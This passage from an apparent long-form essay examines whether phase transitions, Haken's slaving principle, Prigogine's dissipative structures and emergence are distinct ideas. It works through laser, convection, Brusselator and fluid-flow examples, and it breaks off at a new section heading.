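Landau's theory contains the same distinction, because he let the order parameter vary from place to place. The magnetisation becomes a field m(x), and the free energy gains a term that penalises steep changes. For a magnet that varies along one direction, with x measured in grid spacings and no outside field, the equation in Kadanoff's version is

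t m + m³/3 = (1/z) d²m/dx².

It has two constants, t and z. Below Tc, one solution is a wall between a region that points up and a region that points down:

m(x) = √(−3t) tanh((x − x₀)/w), where w² = −2/(zt).

The constants determine the magnetisation on either side of the wall and the wall's thickness, which is set by w and is about six grid spacings at 0.99 Tc when each site has six neighbours. They do not determine the wall's position, x₀. Describing a long bar with a hundred well-separated walls takes a hundred positions, although the law and its two constants are the same. In a solid block the walls are curved surfaces, and no finite list of numbers gives their shape exactly.

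In the neural network that Rajpal and Goodman trained, parameter-space compression also occurred without the other kind of compression. When they scrambled the training target in time, leaving no sequence to learn, the index of parameter-space compression still rose to about 0.85, but the trained layer's ability to predict its own future fell early in training and never recovered.

### Does a finite magnet have a phase transition?

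Strictly speaking, no finite magnet has a sharp transition. The free energy comes from the logarithm of a sum of terms e^(−E/kT), one for each arrangement. A finite sum of these terms is smooth and always positive, so its logarithm is also smooth and the magnetisation cannot jump. Mean-field theory wrongly gives even a small magnet a sharp transition. At a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals, physicists could not agree on whether a sum of these terms could describe a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the matter to a vote.

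A smooth curve can look like a jump when many spins are locked together. If N spins always point the same way, they respond to an outside field h like one spin N times as strong, and their average is tanh(Nh). For one spin, the average changes from down to up over a range of h of about 1. For 10²³ spins, the change happens within about 10⁻²³ of zero, and no instrument could distinguish it from a jump.

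Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether the infinite limit is physically real. Anderson wrote that it is "not only convenient but essential" to treat large systems as undergoing mathematically sharp transitions, and some philosophers hold that the limit itself is real. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, rejects that view. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of the parts, and reduction as deducing one theory from another. Taking the number of atoms, N, to infinity lets a physicist deduce a true jump from the theory of the atoms, so the same behaviour can be both emergent and reducible. But he argues that the physically real behaviour is the very steep change that occurs at finite N. He endorses a proposal by the philosopher Paul Mainwood that a finite system has a phase transition if its infinite counterpart has one and the system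 is large enough. Under this definition, water boiling in a kettle is a phase transition.

Measurements very close to the critical point favour Butterfield. While the correlation length is much smaller than the sample, the data look as they would for an infinite system. Once the two lengths become comparable, the peaks that would be infinite in such a system are tall, narrow and finite. In a thin film, the behaviour changes from three-dimensional to two-dimensional when the correlation length reaches the film's thickness. A theory of the infinite magnet alone would miss these effects. Butterfield acknowledges that his argument is limited because most systems have no well-defined infinite version to compare them with.

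## What does the slaving principle say, and when does it fail?

The ordered light of a laser appears at a sharp threshold, as the order in a magnet does when it cools. Unlike the magnet's order, it lasts only while energy flows through the device. Close to the threshold, a single variable describes the light. The German physicist Hermann Haken generalized this case into the *slaving principle*, which states that near an instability, a few slow variables determine the values of all the fast ones.

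Kröger's *Hermann Haken* (2015) recounts that Haken was at Bell Laboratories in 1960 when the first laser was announced. He then took a chair in Stuttgart and competed with two American groups to develop a quantum theory of the laser. In 1969 he and his doctoral student Robert Graham noticed that the laser's threshold resembles a phase transition, although a laser constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings. Haken then looked for the same mathematics in fluids, chemical reactions and living things. He named the project *synergetics*, the science of cooperation.

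### One wave and many atoms

A gas laser is a tube of atoms with a mirror at each end. An outside source, the pump, keeps exciting the atoms. An excited atom can emit light on its own at a random moment, as in an ordinary lamp. A passing light wave can also trigger the emission, and the new light is in step with that wave. The mirrors send light travelling along the tube back past the atoms many times, so it can trigger a lot of emission.

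At low pump power, every wave in the tube loses light faster than the atoms add to it, so it dies out and the laser shines like a lamp. More pumping excites more atoms, which raises the gain. At a critical power, the gain of one wave equals its losses, and just above that power this wave grows while all the others still decay. The electrons in the atoms quickly start to oscillate in step with it. As the wave grows, it also uses up excited atoms, which lowers the gain until it equals the losses again and the wave stops growing.

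The pump power is the control parameter, and the strength of the wave is the order parameter. In his 1980 article *Synergetics*, Haken describes the atoms as "slaved" by the wave, and adds that the word carries no ethical judgement. The atoms also influence the wave, which exists only because they emit it.

### Eliminating a fast variable

Two equations are enough to show the reduction:

du/dt = λu − us

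ds/dt = −γs + u²

For the laser, u is the strength of the wave and s is the amount by which the wave has lowered the gain. The constant λ is the growth rate of a very weak wave, negative below the threshold and positive above it. The wave uses up excited atoms in proportion to its intensity, u², and the pump replaces them at the rate γ.

If γ is much larger than λ, s settles almost at once to the value at which its two terms cancel, and then follows u as u slowly changes. We can therefore set s ≈ u²/γ in the first equation, which gives

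du/dt = λu − u³/γ.

If λ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the wave needs about 100 units of time to grow appreciably, while s adjusts in about one. The wave stops growing at u = √(λγ) = 0.1, where s = 0.01. The full pair of equations gives the same resting values, because the delay in s has no effect when nothing is changing.

The reduced equation also explains the resemblance to a magnet. In it, u moves downhill on the curve V = −λu²/2 + u⁴/(4γ), which has one valley when λ is negative and two when λ is positive, like Landau's free energy above and below the critical temperature.

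The reduction is larger when there are more fast variables. Suppose a million of them each lower the gain, and each follows ds/dt = −γs + cu² with its own γ and c. If every γ is much larger than λ, each variable settles to cu²/γ, and the equation for the wave becomes du/dt = λu − Cu³, where C is the sum of all the ratios c/γ. This one equation replaces a million and one, and adding another million fast variables would change only the value of C.

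### How large is the error?

The formula s ≈ u²/γ treats s as if it kept up with u perfectly. While the wave is growing, s lags a little. To correct for this, we can guess that s = cu² with an unknown c. As long as u is small, it grows at the rate λ, so u² grows at the rate 2λ and ds/dt is about 2λcu². Putting this into the second equation gives 2λc = −γc + 1, so

s ≈ u²/(γ + 2λ).

With λ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the simple formula is 2% too high during the early growth. (Close to the resting state the lag disappears, and the corrected formula needs a further term, in u⁴, to reproduce that.) The error grows with λ:

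| λ, with γ = 1 | Simple formula for s during early growth | How u reaches its resting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% too high | smoothly |
| 0.1 | 20% too high | smoothly |
| 0.5 | twice the true value | overshoots by about 10%, then oscillates |
| 1 | three times the true value | overshoots by about 29%, then oscillates |

The oscillation begins when λ exceeds γ/8. A single equation for u cannot produce it, because an oscillating u passes through the same value both rising and falling, and the equation allows only one direction of motion at each value. The reduction therefore gives the wrong kind of behaviour well before λ reaches γ.

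### The centre manifold theorem

If we plot u against s, the full model traces a path that drops quickly onto a curve and then moves slowly along it. The *centre manifold theorem* guarantees such a curve, or a surface with more dimensions, near a resting state where some modes (patterns of change, each with its own rate of growth or decay) have a rate of exactly zero and all the others decay. The surface has one dimension for each zero-rate mode. A path that starts on the surface stays on it while it remains near the resting state, and neighbouring paths approach the surface exponentially fast. The motion within the surface determines whether the resting state is stable.

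In the two-variable model the theorem applies at λ = 0. To extend it to small positive λ, mathematicians treat λ as an additional variable that never changes. The surface is then s = u²/γ − 2λu²/γ² + …, which matches the corrected formula expanded in powers of λ. Haken's principle covers the same cases, but he also worked out versions with random noise, which the theorem omits. Noise matters in a laser because chance emissions start the wave.

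The theorem holds only in some neighbourhood of the resting state, and it does not say how large that neighbourhood is.

### Why the slow modes have to be nearly neutral

Kuramoto and Nakao's *On the Concept of Dynamical Reduction* (2019) identifies the slaving principle with an older technique, adiabatic elimination. It argues that the technique requires a system close to one with a perfectly neutral mode, meaning a mode that neither grows nor decays once displaced. In that ideal system, everything that decays disappears, and the long-term behaviour contains a constant that can take any value. A real system differs slightly from the ideal one, which makes this "constant" drift. The drifting constant is the slow variable, and the rest of the system is a function of it. A system whose modes all decay quickly has no such constant, and so no slow variable.

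Kuramoto and Nakao name two general sources of neutral modes. One is a bifurcation, a point where changing a control parameter makes the old state unstable. One mode's rate passes through zero there, while the others keep their ordinary rates. The laser threshold is an example.

The other source is a broken continuous symmetry. The equations for a steadily ticking clock are the same at every moment, so they equally allow the clock to run a quarter of a second ahead. If we push the clock off its regular cycle, it returns to the cycle but keeps any time it gained or lost. Its position along the cycle, the *phase*, is neutral however strongly the clock swings.

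This is why *phase reduction* works far from any bifurcation, where the centre manifold method does not. It replaces the amplitude near a threshold with the phase of a fully developed oscillation, and it requires weak disturbances instead of small amplitudes. For an oscillator with phase φ and natural frequency ω, the reduced equation is

dφ/dt = ω + Z(φ)·P(t),

where P is the disturbance and Z measures how far a push at each point of the cycle moves the phase forward or back. If the disturbance comes from another identical oscillator, we can average over one cycle, and the effect then depends only on the difference between the two phases. Suppose that each oscillator's speed changes by −K times the sine of its lead over the other. The difference δ then follows dδ/dt = −2K sin δ. For positive K it shrinks to zero, and the two oscillators run in step.

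One method is accurate only near a bifurcation, and the other only when coupling is very weak. Kuramoto and Nakao think these limits matter less for qualitative understanding, because many different systems share the same reduced equation. Physicists can therefore study that equation to discover kinds of behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

### What happens when a condition is missing?

The laser calculation required the laser to be close to an instability, to have a gap between its slow and fast rates, and to have few slow modes. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

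**Far from the instability.** Suppose λ = 1 and γ = 100. The gap is as wide as before, and s still follows u to within 2%. But u now settles at 10 instead of 0.1, so terms we could ignore for a weak wave may matter. For example, the model is based on the assumption that the wave uses up only a small part of the available gain. If we drop that assumption and keep s fast, the resting intensity of the laser is proportional to p − 1, where p is the pump power divided by its threshold value. The cubic equation gives 1 − 1/p instead. The two differ by 1% when the pump is 1% above threshold, but at twice the threshold power the cubic equation gives half the true intensity.

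Slaving still works in that case, and one variable is still enough. But the standard equation that lasers share with other systems no longer applies, so a physicist has to derive a new one from the details of the particular device.

The slaving principle fails when the slaved variable s changes about as fast as the order parameter u, because the present value of u then no longer determines what u will do next. In neodymium lasers, for example, the excited atoms take roughly 0.2 milliseconds to recover, much longer than the light takes to build up, so the beam's power rises and falls several times before it settles.

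An observer who can see only u could still predict the two-variable model from u and its rate of change, because the first equation gives s = λ − (du/dt)/u. The upper level made of u alone is therefore still closed if it includes u's past, but its state then takes two numbers instead of one.

Moving away from an instability often closes the gap too. In 1975 Haken pointed out that the equations for a single-wave laser have the same form as three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used in 1963 to describe a fluid heated from below. When the heating is 1% above its critical value, the unstable mode in Lorenz's model grows at a rate of 0.009, and the other two decay at rates of 2.7 and 11. At 28 times the critical heating, the unstable mode grows at a rate of 11.8, but one of the modes it should be slaving still decays at only 2.7. The motion is then chaotic, meaning that it never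 repeats and that tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate. Chaos in equations of this kind requires at least three variables, so no reduction to one or two could reproduce it.

Haken accepted that systems with a few order parameters, such as three, can behave chaotically, so a system with few upper-level variables may still be unpredictable over long periods.

In the earlier example, a million variables lower the wave's gain. If ten of them recover as slowly as the wave grows, the reduced description needs eleven variables, those ten and u. If half of them are slow, it needs half a million and one. The fast half can still be eliminated, but the upper level is no longer low-dimensional.

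Phase reduction routinely produces upper levels with many variables. For 1,000 weakly coupled oscillators with ten variables each, it reduces 10,000 variables to 1,000, because each oscillator has one neutral phase. Doubling the number of oscillators doubles the number of phases. More accurate phase equations keep the same number of variables but add terms that depend on three phases at once, then four, and so on.

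For oscillators spread continuously through space, such as a chemical mixture that pulses everywhere, Kuramoto and Nakao reduce the state at each point to an amplitude and a phase, so the reduced description is still a field. They write that there is no clear concept of a centre manifold with infinitely many dimensions, so they rely on a physical argument: close to the threshold, neighbouring points differ so little that each one behaves like a single, slightly disturbed oscillator. Large fluids far above their thresholds also cannot be described by a short list of variables, because many modes become unstable at once.

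### Fingers, faces and cities

Haken thought the principle applied far beyond physics. The best-tested case is an experiment by the neuroscientist Scott Kelso, in which volunteers moved both index fingers in time with a metronome. They began in antiphase, with the fingers alternating. As the beat sped up, the fingers involuntarily switched to moving in phase. They never switched from in phase to antiphase, even when the beat slowed again.

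Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz explained this in 1985 with one order parameter, the difference φ between the phases of the two fingers, which moves downhill on the curve

V = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ.

The curve always has a valley at φ = 0, where the fingers move in phase. It has a second valley at 180°, the antiphase pattern, as long as b is greater than a/4. A faster beat lowers the ratio b/a until the second valley disappears. The fingers then move in phase, and keep doing so even if the beat slows down again. The model also predicts that antiphase movement becomes more erratic, and recovers more slowly from a nudge, as the switch approaches. Kelso (2025), in *The motionable mind*, a tribute to Haken, reports that the distribution of switching times also matched the model.

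This is good evidence that one variable describes the coordination of two fingers. It is weaker evidence for slaving, because the derivation starts from one oscillator for each finger and leaves out the neurons and muscles that produce the oscillations. Haken warned in 1980 that very different systems can behave alike, so large-scale behaviour does not reveal the underlying mechanism.

Kelso thinks the model is incomplete. He had told the volunteers not to resist if they felt the pattern changing. People who try to hold the antiphase pattern can keep it up at speeds where it would otherwise break down. Some researchers add a term for this effort. Kelso prefers to let the strength of the random fluctuations depend on the person's intention, but he has not yet tested this proposal. On either account, φ is a closed upper level only while the instructions stay the same. To predict behavior across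 different instructions, the model must also represent what the person is trying to do.

Haken's claims about perception are more ambitious. *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?* (Haken, 2017) treats the concept of a particular face as an order parameter that enslaves the firing of neurons when someone recognises the face. The approach appealed to some Gestalt psychologists, who study how people perceive whole patterns. They hoped it would let them measure ideas that had remained qualitative, according to Luccio's *In memoriam Hermann Haken*.

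Haken extended the same language to social life. In a crowded pool, swimmers start to move in a circle, and anyone who gets in has to join them. A baby learns the language spoken around it, and the language in turn exists only because people speak it. Other researchers have applied synergetics to economics, politics and the growth of cities. Haken gave his social examples as illustrations and measured no rates, so nobody can check whether the fast variables in them are fast enough. He acknowledged that many sociologists object to the word "enslavement" because people are free to decide, and replied that enslavement comes in different strengths. But if a swimmer can choose to go against the circle, the swimmer's motion is not a function of the order parameter in the way that s is a function of u.

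Haken died in August 2024, and the recent retrospectives are mostly warm. The German Physical Society's memorial session, *In Memoriam of Hermann Haken* (DPG, 2025), credited him with recognising early how common phase transitions are outside equilibrium, and described synergetics as a theory with countless applications in living and inanimate nature. Atmanspacher (2025), in *Synergetics*, credits the programme with "philosophical profundity". Hutt, in *Synergetics*, a commentary for the Santa Fe Institute's collection of foundational papers, counts communities and cities among self-organised systems, but notes that the modes and their interactions are specific to each system. For a city, then, someone has to find the slow variables before the principle can be used to describe the fast ones. Haken conceded in 1980 that the "soft" sciences would lack the algorithms for doing so, although he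 thought the concepts would still apply.

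## Are dissipative structures, phase transitions, slaving and emergence the same thing?

Haken's synergetics developed alongside two similar programmes, according to *Active matter synchronization and synergetics* (2025). In 1977, the year Haken founded his book series on synergetics, Grégoire Nicolis and Ilya Prigogine published a book on self-organisation in systems far from equilibrium. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster published one on the self-organisation of molecules in 1979. Prigogine also won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on thermodynamics, "particularly the theory of dissipative structures" (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1977*).

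A *dissipative structure* is order that exists only while energy or matter flows through the system. A laser beam is an example because it vanishes when the pump stops, whereas a salt crystal keeps its shape in a sealed jar.

### Exporting entropy

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls. An *open system*, which exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings, can keep its entropy constant or lower it if it passes enough entropy to its surroundings.

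A layer of water is at 310 K (37 °C) at the bottom and 300 K at the top. Heat that crosses a boundary carries entropy equal to the heat divided by the temperature there. If 93,000 joules enter at the bottom, they bring in 300 joules per kelvin of entropy, and when the same amount of heat leaves at the top, it takes out 310. Since the layer stays in the same state, processes inside it must have produced the extra 10. *The world beyond physics* (2022) quotes Prigogine's summary of this, that entropy is "the price of structure".

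Producing entropy does not guarantee structure. For a given heat flow between the same two temperatures, water produces the same amount of entropy whether it lies still and conducts the heat or turns over in regular rolls.

### Convection rolls and chemical clocks

Warm water at the bottom of the layer is lighter than the water above it, so a patch that starts to rise tends to keep rising. Viscosity slows the patch, and it loses its extra heat to its surroundings. The *Rayleigh number* compares these effects:

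R = gαΔT d³/(νκ).

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is how much the fluid expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference, d is the depth, ν is the viscosity divided by the density, and κ is the rate at which heat spreads. Between two solid plates, rolls appear when R passes about 1,708. For water at room temperature, this requires a temperature difference of about 1 °C in a layer 5 millimetres deep and about 0.12 °C in a layer 1 centimetre deep.

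Just above the critical value, one pattern grows while the others still decay, as in a laser. Each roll is about as wide as the layer is deep. Neighbouring rolls turn in opposite directions, and the heating does not determine which of them turn clockwise.

Chemical reactions can form patterns in time. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a stirred mixture changes colour back and forth, and it stops when it has used up its ingredients unless someone keeps supplying more. Prigogine's group studied a simpler imaginary reaction, which chemists call the Brusselator. It has two substances in amounts x and y:

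dx/dt = a − (b + 1)x + x²y

dy/dt = bx − x²y

The constants a and b depend on how fast the outside world supplies the raw materials. The term x²y stands for a step in which two molecules of the first substance and one of the second become three of the first. A substance that speeds up its own production in this way is *autocatalytic*.

The amounts can stay constant at x = a and y = b/a. A small disturbance of this state dies out if b is less than 1 + a² and grows if b is greater. With a = 1, the threshold is b = 2. Just above it, the two amounts settle into a steady cycle that takes about six units of time.

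### What Prigogine claimed about stability

Physicists can find both thresholds from the equations of motion without using entropy. Prigogine wanted a thermodynamic rule that would find such thresholds in any system.

Close to equilibrium, flows are proportional to the forces that drive them. Doubling a small temperature difference doubles the flow of heat. Prigogine argued that in this range a system settles into the state that produces entropy most slowly, given the outside conditions. He also argued that this state is always stable, so patterns can form only far from equilibrium. He and Paul Glansdorff proposed a stability test for states far from equilibrium, based on the *excess entropy production*. We disturb a steady state slightly, multiply the change in each force by the change in the corresponding flow, and add up the products. If the sum is positive for every small disturbance,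 the state is stable.

The test correctly singles out autocatalysis. In an ordinary reaction, adding an ingredient increases both the rate and the force driving the reaction, so multiplying the two changes gives a positive number. An autocatalytic reaction makes more of one ingredient than it uses. Adding that ingredient still raises the rate but weakens the force, so the result is negative.

For the Brusselator, with small disturbances δx and δy, the sum is

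((1 − b)/a)(δx)² + (a³/b)(δy)².

The sum can become negative as soon as b exceeds 1, but the state does not become unstable until b exceeds 1 + a². For a = 3, the oscillation starts at b = 10. A positive sum guarantees stability here, but a negative one does not show that a pattern will form.

In 1974 Joel Keizer and Ronald Fox published examples in which, they argued, the criterion gave the wrong answer. Glansdorff, Prigogine and Nicolis (1974) replied that Keizer and Fox had misunderstood it. Rupe and Crutchfield review the exchange in *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) and report that nobody answered Fox's final counterexample. They also point out that Prigogine's later textbook with Dilip Kondepudi calls the criterion "a necessary but not a sufficient condition for instability".

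Rupe and Crutchfield regard the theory as a failure and suggest that this is because it adds up the entropy of each small region of the system as if the regions were independent. In an organised system the regions are correlated, so the total entropy is less than the sum. Rupe and Crutchfield also doubt that a correct version would add much. The hexagonal cells that Henri Bénard saw in 1900 formed in a layer with an open surface, and Lord Rayleigh's calculation of their threshold did not match. Decades later, M. J. Block proposed that surface tension drives the flow in an open layer, and J. R. A. Pearson repeated the calculation with surface tension in place of buoyancy. They explained the cells by identifying the right force, without using entropy.

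Other critics were harsher. Shalizi's notebook *Dissipative structures* (1997) quotes the physicist Pierre Hohenberg as saying of Prigogine, "I don't know of a single phenomenon his theory has explained." It also cites the biologist Arthur Winfree, who objected that the Belousov–Zhabotinsky mixture, a favourite example of the Brussels group, can be stable when uniform and at rest. A large enough disturbance still sets off waves in it, whereas in Prigogine's account the uniform state must first become unstable.

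None of this casts doubt on the rolls or the oscillations. "Dissipative structure" is still a good name for order that depends on a flow, and we can use it without accepting the theory. Physicists are also still looking for a thermodynamic rule. In *Excess dissipation shapes symmetry breaking in non-equilibrium currents*, Sireci, Peliti and Busiello (2025) split the entropy production of small, noisy systems into a part imposed by outside driving and a part that reflects how the system rearranges itself. From this they derive a more general form of the Glansdorff–Prigogine criterion, but they still describe the way driven systems organise themselves as "not understood under general conditions".

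### Do driven patterns have the rigidity of a crystal?

If you turn one end of a steel rod, the other end turns too, although each atom pulls only on nearby atoms. Anderson and Stein's *Broken Symmetry, Emergent Properties, Dissipative Structures, Life* (1981) explains this by broken symmetry. The energy of a crystal does not depend on which way the whole crystal points, but it does depend on differences in direction between its parts. Twisting one part relative to another takes energy, so a force at one end reaches the other. Anderson and Stein call this *generalised rigidity*, and they count permanent magnetism and superconductivity as further examples.

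They accepted that convection rolls and lasers also break symmetry, but denied that the resemblance is fundamental. An equilibrium system has a free energy that determines its state, and they knew of no counterpart for driven systems. They called Prigogine's attempt to find one "simply incorrect" in the few cases where it had a definite meaning. When a fluid is heated more strongly, steady convection rolls give way to oscillating ones and finally to chaos.

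Anderson and Stein also thought that driven patterns look regular only because of their containers. Laser light settles into a single wave because engineers place the mirrors carefully, while light from natural lasers in space does not seem to. They expected every driven pattern in a real open system without such boundaries to be chaotic and unstable, so they considered convection rolls and lasers poor models for the origin of life. They admitted that living things are stable and depend on a flow of energy, but asked why life should be the one exception.

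Later work has weakened the claim that driven systems lack rigidity. In a fluid at equilibrium, temperature fluctuations are correlated only between points a few molecules apart. *Rigidity and Superfast Signal Propagation in Fluids and Solids* (Kirkpatrick, Belitz and Dorfman, 2020) discusses a fluid with a steady temperature difference across it. A chance upward movement carries fluid into a region with a different temperature, creating a warm or cold patch. The widest movements last longest and create the largest patches, so fluctuations become correlated across the whole layer. Light-scattering experiments have confirmed these correlations.

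Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that correlations of this kind imply a type of rigidity. They calculate that a local disturbance spreads over a distance proportional to time, whereas in ordinary diffusion the distance grows with the square root of time. This happens even in a fluid without rolls, so the result does not show that the rolls themselves are rigid.

A driven system can have order that the same kind of system could not have at equilibrium, and two-dimensional crystals are an example. At equilibrium, every vibration of a crystal has the same average thermal energy, and long waves are so easy to excite that they move distant atoms far out of line. In a flat sheet with short-range forces, this misalignment grows without limit as the sheet gets larger (the Mermin–Wagner theorem). Galliano, Cates and Berthier (2023), in *Two-dimensional crystals far from equilibrium*, simulated particles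 driven by random displacements instead of heat. The vibrations did not have equal energy, the long waves were weak, and the crystal stayed ordered over any distance.

Moving flocks are an earlier example of the same effect, according to *Long-range order in two-dimensional systems with fluctuating active stresses* (2024). Their members can move in the same direction over long distances in two dimensions. In *Enhancing (quasi-)long-range order in a two-dimensional driven crystal*, Maire and Plati (2024) found a way to strengthen the order without removing the effects of heat. Driving does not always help, though. In the crystals and glasses of *Enhanced Long Wavelength Mermin-Wagner Fluctuations in Active Crystals and Glasses* (2024), self-propelled motion strengthened the long waves that disrupt order.

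Anderson and Stein were therefore wrong to expect all driven order to be fragile. They also complained that no general theory explains when driven order will be stable, and this is still true.

### Four different claims

Dissipative structures, phase transitions, slaving and emergence can each be present or absent in a system, and an experimenter would check for each in a different way.

- *Dissipative structure* is a claim about energy flow. The experimenter cuts off the supply of energy and matter and sees whether the order disappears.
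- *Phase transition* is a claim about how a very large system responds to a control parameter. She varies the parameter in samples of different sizes and sees whether the change becomes sharper as the samples get larger.
- *Slaving* is a claim about rates. She disturbs a supposedly fast variable and checks that it returns, well before the order parameter has changed much, to a value that the order parameter determines.
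- *Emergence*, in the sense of closure, is a claim about prediction. She forecasts the upper level from its own past, adds the lower-level details, and sees whether the forecast improves.

A laser just above its threshold can pass all four checks at once, and so can convection in a small container. These were the favourite examples in the 1970s, which helps explain why people came to treat the four ideas as one.

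The shared mathematics also encourages people to treat these ideas as the same. The equation for the strength of a convection roll looks like Landau's equation for a magnet, but Hohenberg and Krekhov call the analogy "formal, rather than physical". The magnet's equation comes from averaging over atoms, whereas physicists derive the convection equation by simplifying the equations of fluid flow near the threshold, and those equations already leave out the molecules.

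The Brusselator has only two variables but a perfectly sharp threshold, whereas a finite magnet never has a perfectly sharp transition. This kind of bifurcation therefore doesn't need a large number of parts.

### Six cases

The table applies the four ideas to six systems, each with a particular upper level.

| System | Upper level | Does the order need a flow of energy? | Is there a phase transition? | Does slaving to a few variables apply? | Is the upper level closed? |
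|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Map of how far each region has moved, and how fast | No | Yes, freezing | No | Yes |
| Ideal gas at rest | Temperature and density | No | No | No | Yes |
| Laser just above threshold | Strength of the light wave | Yes | By analogy | Yes, if the atoms respond fast | Yes |
| Convection rolls just above threshold | Strength of the rolls | Yes | By analogy | Yes, in a small container | Yes |
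| Turbulent flow | Velocity at every point | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes, very nearly |
| Running computer | Values in memory | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The crystal forms at a phase transition and then needs no energy supply to persist. Slaving does not describe how it forms. Water, for example, can stay liquid well below 0 °C until a seed of ice appears, because the liquid still resists small disturbances and no slow mode has begun to grow. Once the crystal exists, an engineer can predict how a bar of it will bend and vibrate from a few elastic constants and a map of how far each part has moved, without following the atoms.

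Of the four concepts, only emergence applies to the ideal gas. The gas has no phase transition because its molecules do not attract one another, so cooling never makes it condense. It has no instability for slaving to start from, and it is not a dissipative structure because it stays as it is in a sealed, insulated box. Shalizi reports in *Emergent Properties* that he proved in his dissertation that thermodynamics emerges from the mechanics of the molecules in this case.

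**The laser** stops emitting light without its pump. Near the threshold, its light wave slaves the atoms if they recover quickly. The threshold resembles a phase transition, but no free energy underlies it. Slaving fails in a neodymium laser, and the answer in the last column then changes unless the upper level includes the state of the atoms as well as the wave.

Convection rolls die away when the heating stops. In a small container, the strength of the rolls determines the faster patterns in the flow. Describing the flow in a very wide layer requires a map of the rolls rather than a single strength.

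**Turbulent flow** also dies away when the stirring stops. It can persist over a wide range of stirring speeds without further transition, and so many of its motions change at similar rates that a few cannot slave the rest. The equations of fluid flow still predict the velocity field without tracking molecules.

**A running computer** turns electricity into heat, and Abbott points out in *Emergence Explained* that pulling the plug stops any computation, however abstract. But the chips would keep their structure without power, so only the activity depends on the flow of energy. Prigogine's account of spontaneous patterns does not apply, because engineers designed the computer's order and no instability produced it. The values in memory form a closed level because the next values depend on them and on the program's input.

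Every row has a "yes" in the last column only because each one lists a suitable upper level. Suppose that we described the convecting layer by its average temperature alone. Two layers can have the same average while one has fully grown rolls and the other has rolls that are just starting. The flow of heat is about to increase in the second layer, but we could not predict this from the average. The layer would still be a dissipative structure with an equally sharp threshold, but this upper level would not be closed. Whether a system shows emergence therefore depends on the coarse-graining as well as on the system itself, unlike whether it depends on a flow of energy.

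### Requiring a jump

If we treat emergence and phase transitions as the same thing, we will call something emergent only if it involves a sudden change. Some definitions of related terms include this requirement. Lawhead, in *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems*, quotes the physicist Sunny Auyang's definition of organisation as the "formation of new structures in the symmetry-breaking of equilibrium systems". An ideal gas breaks no symmetry, so it could not count as organised under such a definition.

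Water is another example. When it boils in an open pan, its density drops abruptly as it turns into steam. But if we first compress it to more than about 218 times atmospheric pressure, then heat it past 374 °C and let it expand, it goes from liquid to vapour without boiling. Temperature and density (or pressure) describe it equally well at every stage of this path, so no abrupt change was needed to make them a good upper level.

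Convection combines both situations. Rupe and Crutchfield define a level as a consistent and self-contained mathematical description, and they find three in a convecting fluid: the statistics of its particles, the equations of fluid flow, and the pattern of cells. The pattern appears at a threshold, but the equations of fluid flow hold equally well below it, where the fluid is still and conducts heat.

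A system too small for a phase transition can still have a property that its parts lack. Lawhead discusses the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam's example of three bits, of which an odd number must be on. The permitted states are 001, 010, 100 and 111. Each bit is on in half of them, and any two bits show all four combinations equally often, so studying the bits singly or in pairs would not reveal the rule. Yet under the rule, any two bits determine the third. The example has no dynamics, so it does not test closure, but it fits the everyday idea that the whole has a regularity its parts lack.

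### Counting order parameters

A second mistake, suggested by slaving, is to treat a small number of order parameters as the mark of emergence. Having only one order parameter does not guarantee that the upper level is closed. Two magnets below the critical temperature can both have an average magnetisation of zero. One has two halves magnetised in opposite directions. The other has just cooled quickly and contains thousands of small regions that grow, merge and disappear. The average may soon drift away from zero in the second magnet but will stay close to zero for much longer in the first. We need a map of the regions to predict this difference.

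A closed upper level can also need many variables. Examples are the crystal's map of movements, the velocity field of a turbulent fluid and the memory of a computer. If emergence required a short list of variables, the equations of fluid flow would describe an emergent level when a heated layer of water forms steady rolls, but not when stronger heating makes it turbulent. Yet the same equations apply in both cases, and they leave out the molecules in both.

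## Why do large fluids and driven systems need so many variables?

Physicists call the equations of fluid flow the Navier–Stokes equations. For a fluid that is hard to compress, such as water, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point and p is the pressure divided by the density. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves along. On the right, pressure pushes the parcel, and viscosity evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parcels. The second equation keeps each parcel's volume constant. The molecules enter only through ν, the viscosity divided by the density. (Convection needs an extra term for buoyancy.)

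If we measure lengths in units of the flow's width L and speeds in units of its typical speed U, the equations keep their form, with 1/Re in place of ν, where Re = UL/ν is the *Reynolds number*. Water moving at 1 metre per second through a channel 1 centimetre wide has a Reynolds number of about 10⁴, as does air at the same speed in a channel 15 centimetres wide. For a given channel shape, the equations therefore have only one constant, but the state has infinitely many variables because it consists of the velocity at every point.

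### How nearly closed is the velocity field?

Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, proved that the equations of fluid motion follow from Newton's laws for hard spheres that collide elastically. As an intermediate step, they used Boltzmann's equation, which tracks how many particles at each place have each velocity. Their proof applies to thin gases, not liquids, but engineers also use the fluid equations for water because the predictions match measurements.

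The equations can also break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an AI system and checked in the proof language Lean, that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. In Lei and Ren's account, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and the highest speed grows without limit as the time of the singularity approaches. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) shows that the total kinetic energy can stay finite as this happens, so the fastest fluid must occupy an ever smaller volume. In a real fluid, that volume would eventually hold too few molecules to have a smooth velocity, and an observer would need the lower level to predict what came next. The proof relies on a specially constructed force, so it does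 not show that stirred water behaves this way.

### Counting the eddies

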